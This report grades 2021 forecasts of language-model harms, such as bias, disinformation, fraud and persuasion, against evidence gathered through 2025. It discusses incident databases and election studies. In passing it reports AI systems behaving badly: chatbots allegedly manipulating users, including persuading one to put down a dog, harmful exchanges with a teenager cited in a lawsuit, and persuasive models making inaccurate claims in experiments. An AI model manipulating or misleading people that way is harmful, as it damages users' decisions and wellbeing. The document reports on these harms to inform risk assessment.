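# How 2021 forecasts of language-model harms compared with harms observed by 2025

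## The 2021 risk lists and the systems they described

A language model is a computer system trained to predict the next piece of text. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly, adding each result to the text so far. In 2021, almost the only people with access to the strongest models were researchers and software developers. That year, several groups published lists of the harms they expected, including prejudice, leaked personal data, propaganda, fraud and lost jobs. Many of the forecasters worked for the companies building the models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published the fullest list, which named 21 risks in six areas. About a year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the general public began to use language models directly.

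### What a language model was in 2021

Formally, a language model represents a probability distribution over sequences of text. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, the DeepMind report, give the standard construction. For a sequence of $n$ pieces, $x_1$ to $x_n$, the model splits the probability of the whole into $n$ factors, one for each piece, and multiplies them together:

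$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one piece of text given all the pieces before it. In training, developers run batches of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the text in the batch becomes more likely. The finished model outputs a probability for each possible next piece, and a separate sampling step picks one. Much of what the forecasters expected to go wrong follows from the fact that this procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or how it affects the reader.

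*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses a somewhat wider definition that includes models that fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. The paper traces the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949 and dates working versions, used in speech recognisers, to the early 1980s. What was new about later models was their size. BERT, a prominent model of 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, while GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes.

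Most of the forecasters had OpenAI's GPT-3 in mind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier "non-sparse" language model, meaning one that uses every parameter in every prediction. For anyone trying to foresee its uses, the change in how people gave it tasks mattered more than its size. Earlier systems typically needed further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. With GPT-3, the user described the task in ordinary words, adding some examples if necessary (usually between ten and a hundred), and the model continued the text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last figure was the best then known for systems that answered without looking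 anything up. The model did badly on some other tests, including certain reading-comprehension sets, but it could write short news articles that human judges had difficulty telling from articles by people.

Few people could use GPT-3 themselves, because OpenAI offered it through a controlled interface and decided who used it and for what. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 saw this control as a real safeguard, since OpenAI could constrain use far more easily than if it had released the model itself. Some doubted that the safeguard would last, because they thought a leading developer might have six to nine months before others reproduced its results.

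In 2021, Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant were well known, and companies ran automated agents for customer service, but Weidinger and colleagues noted that most of these products did not yet use language models. Conversational systems that did, such as Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, were research projects. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-3, had only just launched. The 2021 forecasts about people confiding in a fluent, general-purpose chatbot were extrapolations from voice assistants, laboratory studies and much cruder programs.

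### Seven documents in eleven months

The first of the lists came from a workshop on GPT-3 held on 14 October 2020 by OpenAI, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and researchers from other universities. Tamkin and colleagues published their summary in February 2021. The participants included computer scientists, philosophers, political scientists and cyber policy specialists. They met under the Chatham House Rule, so the summary does not attribute remarks to individuals. They discussed what such models could do and what effects widespread use would have, with topics including disinformation, bias and the economy. The summary records their discussion, including disagreements, and is not presented as a complete inventory. One participant made the point, which still holds, that nobody could determine the range of GPT-3's uses in advance because it accepted any text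 as input.

Two papers followed in March. In one, Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Gebru, then of the organisation Black in AI, and two co-authors challenged the race to build ever larger language models and asked whether researchers had thought enough about the risks. They warned about the environmental impact and financial cost. They also argued that no one can know what a training set of hundreds of gigabytes contains, and that people readily find meaning in fluent text that has none behind it. They recommended considering environmental impact first and collecting no more data than researchers can document.

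The second March paper, DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), came from the field of AI alignment, which studies how to make systems do what people want. Kenton and colleagues examined harms that begin when a designer mistakenly chooses training data or an objective that fails to capture what they meant, and the system produces harmful, deceptive or manipulative language. Earlier work on alignment had mostly concerned machines that act in the physical world, and some of it assumed that a system confined to text could do little serious damage. Kenton and colleagues disputed that assumption. They left malicious use, misplaced trust and job loss to other authors.

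In May, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova published *Truth, Lies, and Automation* at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The paper had the narrowest scope of the seven. It covered how language models could change disinformation, which is false information meant to mislead.

In July, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), from Facebook, Heriot-Watt University and elsewhere, published *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* to help researchers decide whether and how to release a chatbot. They supplied software tests for this purpose and sorted the dangers into the instigator, yea-sayer and impostor effects. An instigator produces harmful content itself, as Microsoft's Tay did in 2016 before the company shut it down. A yea-sayer goes along with harmful content from the user. An impostor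 gives unsafe advice where safety is at stake. The paper's example of this came from an earlier study of voice assistants, in which a volunteer asked Siri how much he could drink while taking the painkiller OxyContin. Siri set an alarm for ten in the evening, and he concluded that he could drink until ten. Dinan and colleagues thought that better data and modelling choices might cure the instigator effect. The other two required a system to recognise a dangerous situation, which they judged much harder.

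*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors at Stanford, appeared in August 2021. It surveyed the benefits and dangers of "foundation models", its term for large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

The DeepMind report came last, in December, although its authors had begun work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021. The bibliography includes papers from September and October, so some revision went on after that. Its purpose was to give laboratories and the public debate one organised list in place of scattered warnings. It draws on all six earlier documents, and four of its 23 authors, Kenton, Weidinger, Gabriel and Irving, had also written the DeepMind paper of March. Agreement among the seven documents is therefore weak evidence that a forecast was sound, because the later authors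 were partly repeating the earlier ones.

### The 21 risks in the DeepMind report

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter conference version of the report, describes how the list was made. The work began with horizon-scanning workshops, structured discussions in which DeepMind researchers from different disciplines tried to name both existing problems and ones that had not yet appeared. A literature review followed, to deepen the analysis and close gaps, covering technical benchmarks, philosophy, gender studies, political science, policy papers and news stories. Weidinger and colleagues then grouped the results by theme. The 2021 text is vaguer about the procedure, but it mentions a hope of involving outside partners and affected communities later, which suggests that those groups had contributed little to the first version.

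The six areas differ in how the harm arises, which matters when judging whether a forecast came true for the predicted reason.

- Discrimination and toxicity arise because the model accurately reproduces unjust or abusive language in its training data.
- Information hazards involve true information that is private or dangerous, which the model has either stored or can infer.
- Misinformation comes from the high probability that a model can assign to false statements, with nobody intending to deceive.
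- Malicious uses need a person who sets out to cause harm.
- Human-computer interaction harms depend on the conversational form itself, which invites trust.
- The last area covers effects on the environment and the economy, which depend on how widely people adopt the technology and who gains from it.

Each of the 21 entries is labeled either "observed", for a well-documented problem that needed a mitigation strategy, or "anticipated", for a risk whose likelihood and circumstances still needed analysis. The table uses the labels from the December 2021 text and shortens some of the risk names.

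| Area | Risk | Label in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed |
| I. | Exclusionary norms | Observed |
| I. | Toxic language | Observed |
| I. | Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Observed |
| II. Information hazards | Leaking private information | Observed |
| II. | Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated |
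| II. | Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information | Anticipated |
| III. Misinformation harms | Disseminating false or misleading information | Observed |
| III. | Material harm from false or poor information, e.g. in medicine or law | Observed |
| III. | Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | Observed |
| IV. Malicious uses | Making disinformation cheaper and more effective | Anticipated |
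| IV. | Fraud, scams and more targeted manipulation | Anticipated |
| IV. | Assisting code for cyber attacks, weapons or malicious use | Anticipated |
| IV. | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated |
| V. Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance or unsafe use through anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to the system) | Anticipated |
| V. | Exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation | Anticipated |
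| V. | Harmful stereotypes through an implied gender or ethnic identity | Observed |
| VI. Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental harms from operating language models | Observed |
| VI. | Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality | Anticipated |
| VI. | Undermining creative economies | Anticipated |
| VI. | Disparate access to benefits | Observed |

In total, eleven of the risks had already been observed and ten were anticipated. All the discrimination and misinformation risks had been observed, while all four malicious uses were only anticipated. The ten anticipated risks are forecasts in the strict sense. The other eleven reflect an expectation that known problems would persist or grow as the models spread.

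A risk could also be labelled "observed" on evidence from systems other than large language models. In the report's appendix, the only reference for exclusionary norms is a study of coreference software, which works out whom a name or pronoun refers to and typically allowed only for "he" or "she". The evidence on gendered assistants comes largely from commercial voice products. But Weidinger and colleagues labelled disinformation as anticipated, even though they wrote that the risk had "already manifested" and cited the automated submissions that swamped a US consultation on internet regulation in 2017. They may have chosen that label because the 2017 bots were not large language models. The 2022 version changed this label and one other.

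Weidinger and colleagues called their list "a snapshot in time" and "merely a starting point", and thought it likely that they had missed risks that would become visible only with time. They also deliberately left out some matters, including anything that depended on capabilities several years away. In the 2022 version, they added that they expected more of the risks labelled as anticipated to become observed ones over time.

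### From a controlled interface to mass use

Weidinger and colleagues had warned that language-model research moved quickly into applications, leaving outsiders little time to prepare. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could converse with a language model, and followed it with a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In November 2023 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told its developer conference that 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's figure for February 2025 was 400 million, and at the October 2025 developer conference Altman said it was more than 800 million. These are the company's own counts, and they exclude users of the rival chatbots that Google, Meta, Anthropic and others had released in the meantime.

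## How to grade a risk list against what happened

An entry title on a risk list, such as "fraud" or "toxic language", is so broad that some later event will almost always match it. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and counts an incident as covered if the company's filing disclosed that type of risk. Matching incidents to the text of the disclosures would have produced fewer matches. A grader has to work from the argument beneath each title to judge the 2021 lists fairly.

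### Extracting the claim

The DeepMind report's entry on fraud shows how the argument behind a listed risk can help in grading it. Weidinger and colleagues thought that language models could make scams more effective, either by writing more personal and convincing text or by keeping up a conversation with the victim. Their argument did not depend on cheaper scam emails, because sending them in bulk already cost very little. Most scams at the time opened with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim replied, so automating a few more exchanges could pick out gullible people cheaply. Grading this entry therefore means checking whether criminals use models in these ways and whether people lose money as a result, rather than whether identical spam has increased.

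*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard form for recording this link between a model and the people it harms. It defines a hazard as a possible source of harm, such as a swimming pool, and a harm as the bad outcome, such as a drowning. Risk combines the likelihood of that outcome with its impact. For language models, the hazard is something the model does, and each card must state what else has to happen before anyone is harmed. Some text causes harm only if somebody uses it in a particular setting, or more than once.

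A grader also needs to note what the forecasters left out. The DeepMind report does not cover risks that depend on combining language with images or other media. A scam that relies on a faked video is therefore not evidence for the report's fraud entry, even if the victim loses money in much the way the entry describes.

### Four questions and five grades

Once the claim is clear, the grader asks whether the harm occurred, whether it came about by the stated mechanism, how its scale compares with the claim, and whether the list gave it proportionate attention. Attention is the hardest of these to measure, though the length of an entry and the detail of its argument are rough guides. In the 2022 version of the DeepMind list, Weidinger and colleagues generally discussed risks labeled "observed" with evidence and possible remedies, and treated those labeled "anticipated" more briefly.

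The answers lead to one of five grades, based on evidence up to 31 December 2025. Later events count as updates.

- Borne out: the harm occurred, by the mechanism stated and at a scale matching the claim.
- Partly borne out: the harm occurred, but on a smaller scale or by a different mechanism.
- Underweighted: the list included the harm but gave it far less attention than the outcome warranted.
- Missed: the harm was not on the list.
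- Ungradable: the claim is too loose, or the evidence too thin, to decide.

A harm that occurred just as the forecasters described still deserves the grade "underweighted" if they gave it only a sentence or two. A harm they deliberately excluded counts as missed, because the list gave readers no warning of it, but the reason for the exclusion should appear beside the grade.

None of the five grades is for a forecast that failed outright, because the DeepMind entries set no deadlines. If a harm had not appeared by the end of 2025, that does not refute the forecast, so the risk is ungradable. This favours the forecasters, and it means that the share of risks borne out is not a success rate.

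### What each kind of evidence can show

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases, drawn mostly from the press, in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports. Such a database can document that a type of harm has happened, and often how, but it is a poor guide to how common the harm is.

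*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone must detect it, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. Biases at these stages multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each stage and another has a 50% chance. The database would then include 53% of cases of the first kind and 1.6% of the second, so two equally common harms would seem to differ in frequency by a factor of 34. The cases most likely to get through are sudden and dramatic, with English-speaking victims who complain publicly.

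The number of press reports attached to an incident is no better a measure of its importance. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident. One such contributor said they stopped adding reports when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Geography also matters, since *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) attributes 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another incident database, to the United States and 5.9% to China.

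In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, where people review each case. They left out the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) because it gathers incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Even in the reviewed databases, reports did not always establish that anyone had been harmed. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The researchers could not tell whether this was the wrong decision but assumed it was, and they treated other unclear cases the same way.

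Databases that record single events also tend to omit harms that build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce one reportable event. A low count is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of dependence, much weaker than it would be against a forecast of fatal crashes.

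Incident counts also need to be compared with usage. ChatGPT's weekly users increased about eightfold in the two years to October 2025, so incidents could have risen eightfold with no change in the risk to each user. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, tries to compare incidents with usage and finds the two hard to separate. Public interest in AI rises with its use and produces more reports, but journalists may stop covering individual failures once a technology becomes routine.

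Developers' threat reports describe misuse that companies have found on their own services. These reports are especially useful for showing how misuse happens, because companies can examine conversations that outsiders never see. The totals are less useful because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, they depend on how much a company invests in detection, and the criteria can change. The totals also include harms that the company prevented. A banned account is evidence of an attempt, but it may not show whether anyone was harmed.

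Court filings can make private conversations public. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, quotes exchanges between ChatGPT and a 16-year-old from his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI over his death. But a complaint contains only the evidence one side selected, and its account of what caused the harm is an allegation until a court has tested it.

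Official complaint statistics cover many more people and can quantify losses. But scam victims usually cannot tell whether a language model wrote the messages, so the statistics do not show whether models caused a rise in reported fraud. Researchers can test cause directly in randomised experiments by giving a model to randomly chosen participants and comparing them with the rest. The result applies to the people and task in the experiment, and does not show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Surveys can detect slow harms that no database records, but they rely on what people say about themselves, and the links they find can be hard to interpret. A link between loneliness and chatbot use, for example, could mean that lonely people seek out chatbots. A firm grade usually needs one kind of source to show how the harm happens and another to show how widespread it is.

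### How a label can mislead: disinformation

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind sometimes called a risk "observed" on much less than a record of harm. They classed disinformation as anticipated in December 2021 and as observed in June 2022. By then they had changed the definition so that a risk counted as observed if there was evidence of it in language models.

The evidence had barely changed. Both versions cite a test in which human raters could not distinguish a model's fake news from articles by people, CSET's report on automated disinformation, and a college student who used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news. The 2021 version gives more detail about the student, whose blog post reached first place on the website Hacker News, where few readers noticed that a model had written it. Neither entry documents a propaganda campaign that used a large language model. The new definition probably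 explains the change of label better than any event in those six months.

The test with human raters showed that a model can write false news that passes for human work, which the risk cards would call a hazard. Harm follows only if somebody wants to deceive, the text reaches readers, and some of them believe it or lose trust in what they read. The grade for disinformation therefore has to be based on events after 2021, whichever label the risk carried.

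A convincing demonstration does not guarantee that much harm will follow. Carlini spent years studying attacks that slightly change an image so that a system labels a cat as guacamole. The attacks work, but he now writes that people didn't really have to worry about them.

### Studies that compare risk lists with incidents

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a large database of risks taken from published lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The researchers found 43 of the documents through a systematic search and added 31 that experts recommended. They classify each risk by cause (whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release) and sort its effects into seven domains. They developed those domains from DeepMind's taxonomy, so some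 of the agreement between the repository and DeepMind's list comes from that shared origin. The repository records which risks the documents mention but doesn't measure how likely those risks are. For example, only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, but this doesn't mean such risks are improbable.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, which Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), compared the 967 risks in an earlier version of the repository with developers' concerns and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The repository's risks represented researchers' concerns. For the developers' concerns, the team collected 461,181 model cards, documents that describe a model and its limits, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85%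 of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because developers had left the default template unchanged. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates, from the rest. It also sorted the mentions and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. In a check on 50 of the developers' risks, its choices agreed with human ones 84% of the time.

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
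|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus technical failures and limits | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The first row combines two domains, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the other rows. Discrimination and toxicity made up a larger share of developers' mentions (44%) than of incidents in the database (27%), as did technical failures (37% against 24%). Developers rarely mentioned malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. The gap for researchers on malicious use was modest (17% of mentions against 22% of incidents), though Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlooked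 it too. Researchers' shortfall on misinformation was proportionally larger.

The incident column has all the biases of press coverage, so it can't be treated as the true distribution of harm. It also includes every kind of AI, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray. Both of the paper's examples of malicious use are deepfake videos, which the DeepMind report did not try to cover. In the developers' column, a single warning could count many times, because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others.

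Rao and colleagues also interpret the gaps unevenly. They see a blind spot when incidents exceed researchers' mentions, but when mentions exceed incidents, as with socioeconomic harm, they credit the researchers with looking ahead, because such harms develop slowly and attract less news coverage. That may well be right for socioeconomic harm, but a grader who applied the same reasoning to every risk could never find that one had been overstated.

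Two other comparisons show how much the results depend on which incidents a study includes. *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and others, 2024) applied a DeepMind taxonomy to incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, it covered 639 incidents and found that the great majority harmed the person using the system. In the 499 generative-AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied, most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system, and malicious use was a common cause. They found only one harm, "overburdening ecosystems", that was absent from the earlier literature they reviewed. That finding doesn't test the 2021 lists, because the literature included a taxonomy from 2024.

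*Whose Risks Count?* leaves out privately held developers such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

### Objections to grading at all

The 2021 lists contain many statements that a model "may" or "could" do something, which are too vague to be proved wrong. Vagueness is common in risk lists. Slattery and colleagues could classify only 1,480 of their 1,725 entries by cause, partly because some entries gave too little information. Carlini suggests writing if-then statements in advance. For example, he supports the open release of models as long as they cannot easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon, and he has committed to changing his mind if they can. The 2021 lists contain few such statements, and anyone who reconstructs them now knows how things turned out. Grading each entry against the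 mechanism published with it limits the influence of hindsight, but an entry without a usable mechanism cannot be graded.

The prevented-harm objection is harder to answer. Weidinger and colleagues published their list partly to guide action before problems arose. If developers took a warning seriously and fixed the problem, the forecast would look wrong even though it had helped prevent the harm. Some entries explicitly allow for this. In the one on stereotypes, for example, Weidinger and colleagues expect unfair bias to recur "unless corrective action is taken". In such cases a grader can compare systems with and without the safeguard, or the same system before and after it was introduced. If the harm persists only where the safeguard is absent, the warning was probably sound. The grader still records the harm that occurred, and gives prevention as an explanation for its smaller scale.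 But anyone who makes this defence should have to name the safeguard and show that it worked, because otherwise the defence could excuse any failed prediction.

Finally, a list without probabilities is not a forecast in the strict sense. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

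$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event adds 0.01 to the sum if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. The 2021 lists give no values for $p_i$, so nobody can calculate a score, and a group that listed every possible harm would never miss one. The lists still contain weaker predictions that a grader can check. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues defined an anticipated risk as one "sufficiently likely to merit attention", which is a judgement about probability even without a number. They also committed to particular mechanisms, and gave some risks several pages and others a few lines.

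## Disinformation and surveillance

The DeepMind report makes four claims about disinformation, which need separate grades. Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make false content cheaper to produce. They also expected it to become more persuasive, partly because a model could hold a conversation and adapt to each reader. They thought the biggest risk was arguably false majority opinions, where a few operators make it look as if many people hold a view. Finally, they expected machine-written text to be hard to detect. They were less sure that propagandists would use the models, since simpler methods already worked.

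### What GPT-3 could do in 2021

Much of the evidence behind the forecast came from CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after further training |
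| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Easily copied the style; effect on potential followers unclear |
| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of particular groups | Credible within minutes, with a human operator |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change readers' views | Changed some survey answers, with a human operator |

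The rewriting test used only five Associated Press articles, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The persuasion test was larger. IFLScience's *AI writes false news remarkably well with little human input* gives the sample as 1,171 Americans and reports that GPT-3 was at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time. On one question, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected. But the survey gave respondents the messages, so it did not test whether a real campaign could reach readers.

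CSET called its results a low-end estimate because a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples. It still expected GPT-3 to help human propagandists rather than replace them all. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes CSET as saying that no existing autonomous system could "replace the entirety of the IRA", the Internet Research Agency, which ran Russia's covert campaign around the 2016 US election.

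### Cheaper to produce

Participants at the October 2020 workshop on GPT-3 disagreed about whether automation would save propagandists money. According to Tamkin and colleagues, sceptics thought that human labour might still be more cost-effective, and that fears about photography and Photoshop had already made the public more alert to fakes. Others thought a model would be much cheaper than training and paying people. Both sides agreed that someone should measure the difference.

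The Internet Research Agency gives some idea of how much disinformation people can produce without language models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the agency's team at 400 people, who at their peak published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is two or three items a week per person, so writing was probably only part of the work. A model that wrote the items for free would save that part, but someone would still have to run the accounts.

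*Generative propaganda*, a field study by Morgan Wack and colleagues, comes closest to the measurement the workshop wanted. It examines DCWeekly.org, which BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers had exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network, and compares nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators began using AI tools. Output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and the range of content shifted. In a survey experiment, the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. These results are good evidence for the forecast, although other things may have changed at the site over the same period and the survey's respondents were not its real audience.

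By 2025 private contractors were benefiting too. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, told Axios for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. The evidence supports the claim about cost, but nobody has published a comparison of wages and computing bills to show how large the saving is.

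Workshop participants had also asked whether to worry more about spam for profit or state propaganda. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* gave an early answer in March 2022. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. It then stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promotions for dubious medical products and the roleplay of racist fantasies. The post gives no totals for each kind of misuse, so it can't be used to rank them, but it shows that the forecasters' attention was too narrow. The DeepMind report covers scams, the other profit-driven misuse, in a separate entry.

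OpenAI had also misjudged the form disinformation would take. Because earlier influence operations had involved long misleading articles, the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study found that these limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

### The audiences that campaigns reached

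The influence campaigns that companies have caught using language models have rarely reached large audiences. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. None scored above 2, which meant they were active on several platforms but there was no sign that genuine communities had taken them up.

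In a January 2025 report on the misuse of its chatbot, Gemini, Google said propagandists had used it for research, translation, drafting and inventing personas. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of this use. Google concluded that these users had become more productive but had not gained new capabilities. It gave no audience figures for the campaigns. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's major elections. It described covert operations' gains from AI as incremental.

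All three companies have an interest in reporting that their products did little damage. Axios reported that the outside check on them weakened in 2025, when three US government bodies cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign campaigns. Independent studies of elections are therefore valuable, and their findings mostly match the companies' reports.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, followed the elections of 2023 and 2024. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports that, before Britain's July 2024 vote, the researchers had found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, some of which had yet to take place. They confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign, and the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated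 content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they saw no meaningful effect on the British, French or European results. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the institute's finding that the volume of such content was "far higher", though still moderate, in the US presidential campaign.

In evidence to the UK Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute gave two reasons for the small effect. First, influencers and politicians spread far more misleading content by ordinary means than anyone did with AI. Second, people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes deepened partisan divisions without winning over undecided voters.

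Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly concluded in December 2024 that demand for misleading material limits its effect more than supply does. They reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *WIRED* and found no intention to deceive in half of them. They judged that somebody could have made content similar to the deceptive ones without AI at modest expense, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor.

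Much of this election evidence concerns faked images, audio and video, which the DeepMind report excluded. Counting viral cases also misses the report's main worry about disinformation, which was campaigns of thousands of comments that each attract little notice. The election studies are therefore a weak test of the claims about text, but they do count against the broader warning that fakes that are cheap to produce would overwhelm political debate.

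### More persuasive, but hardly more personal

Laboratory results on persuasion look much more alarming. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their average with that of a control group who had no such conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points.

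Models were more persuasive in conversation, as Weidinger and colleagues had expected. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in a dialogue than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive. Personalisation had very little effect. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party, and trained some models on such data. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point.

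The amount of information had the largest effect on persuasion. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Models were also less accurate under that instruction. 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so a campaign could persuade people without lying to them.

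The experiments also show a weakness in one safeguard that the 2021 forecasters relied on, a developer's control over its own model. The team trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who did the same on a private computer would not appear in a developer's threat report.

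*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in June 2026, after the cut-off, compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters were paid to research the issues and to win, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. When the researchers made a model write messages as short and as slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 increased people's charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

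The evidence partly supports the claim that models would make disinformation more persuasive and personal. Models can persuade people, especially in conversation, but tailoring the message to the individual adds almost no persuasive effect. These findings come from experiments, and no campaign documented by the end of 2025 had a similar effect on voters.

### Why large effects in experiments leave small traces in elections

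Suppose that a campaign gets a share $r$ of the electorate to have a persuasive conversation, and that each conversation moves opinion by $e$ points on average. Across the whole electorate, the shift is

$$\Delta = r \times e$$

In a follow-up added in September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the average effect of a conversation with a model was 12.9 points immediately afterwards and 1.9 points five to ten months later. If a campaign reached 1% of voters, a hypothetical figure but a generous one for the operations described above, it would shift overall opinion by 0.13 points at first, and the effect would fall to 0.02 points some months later. No election study could detect a change that small, so researchers should expect to find "no measurable effect" even if every conversation works as it does in the laboratory.

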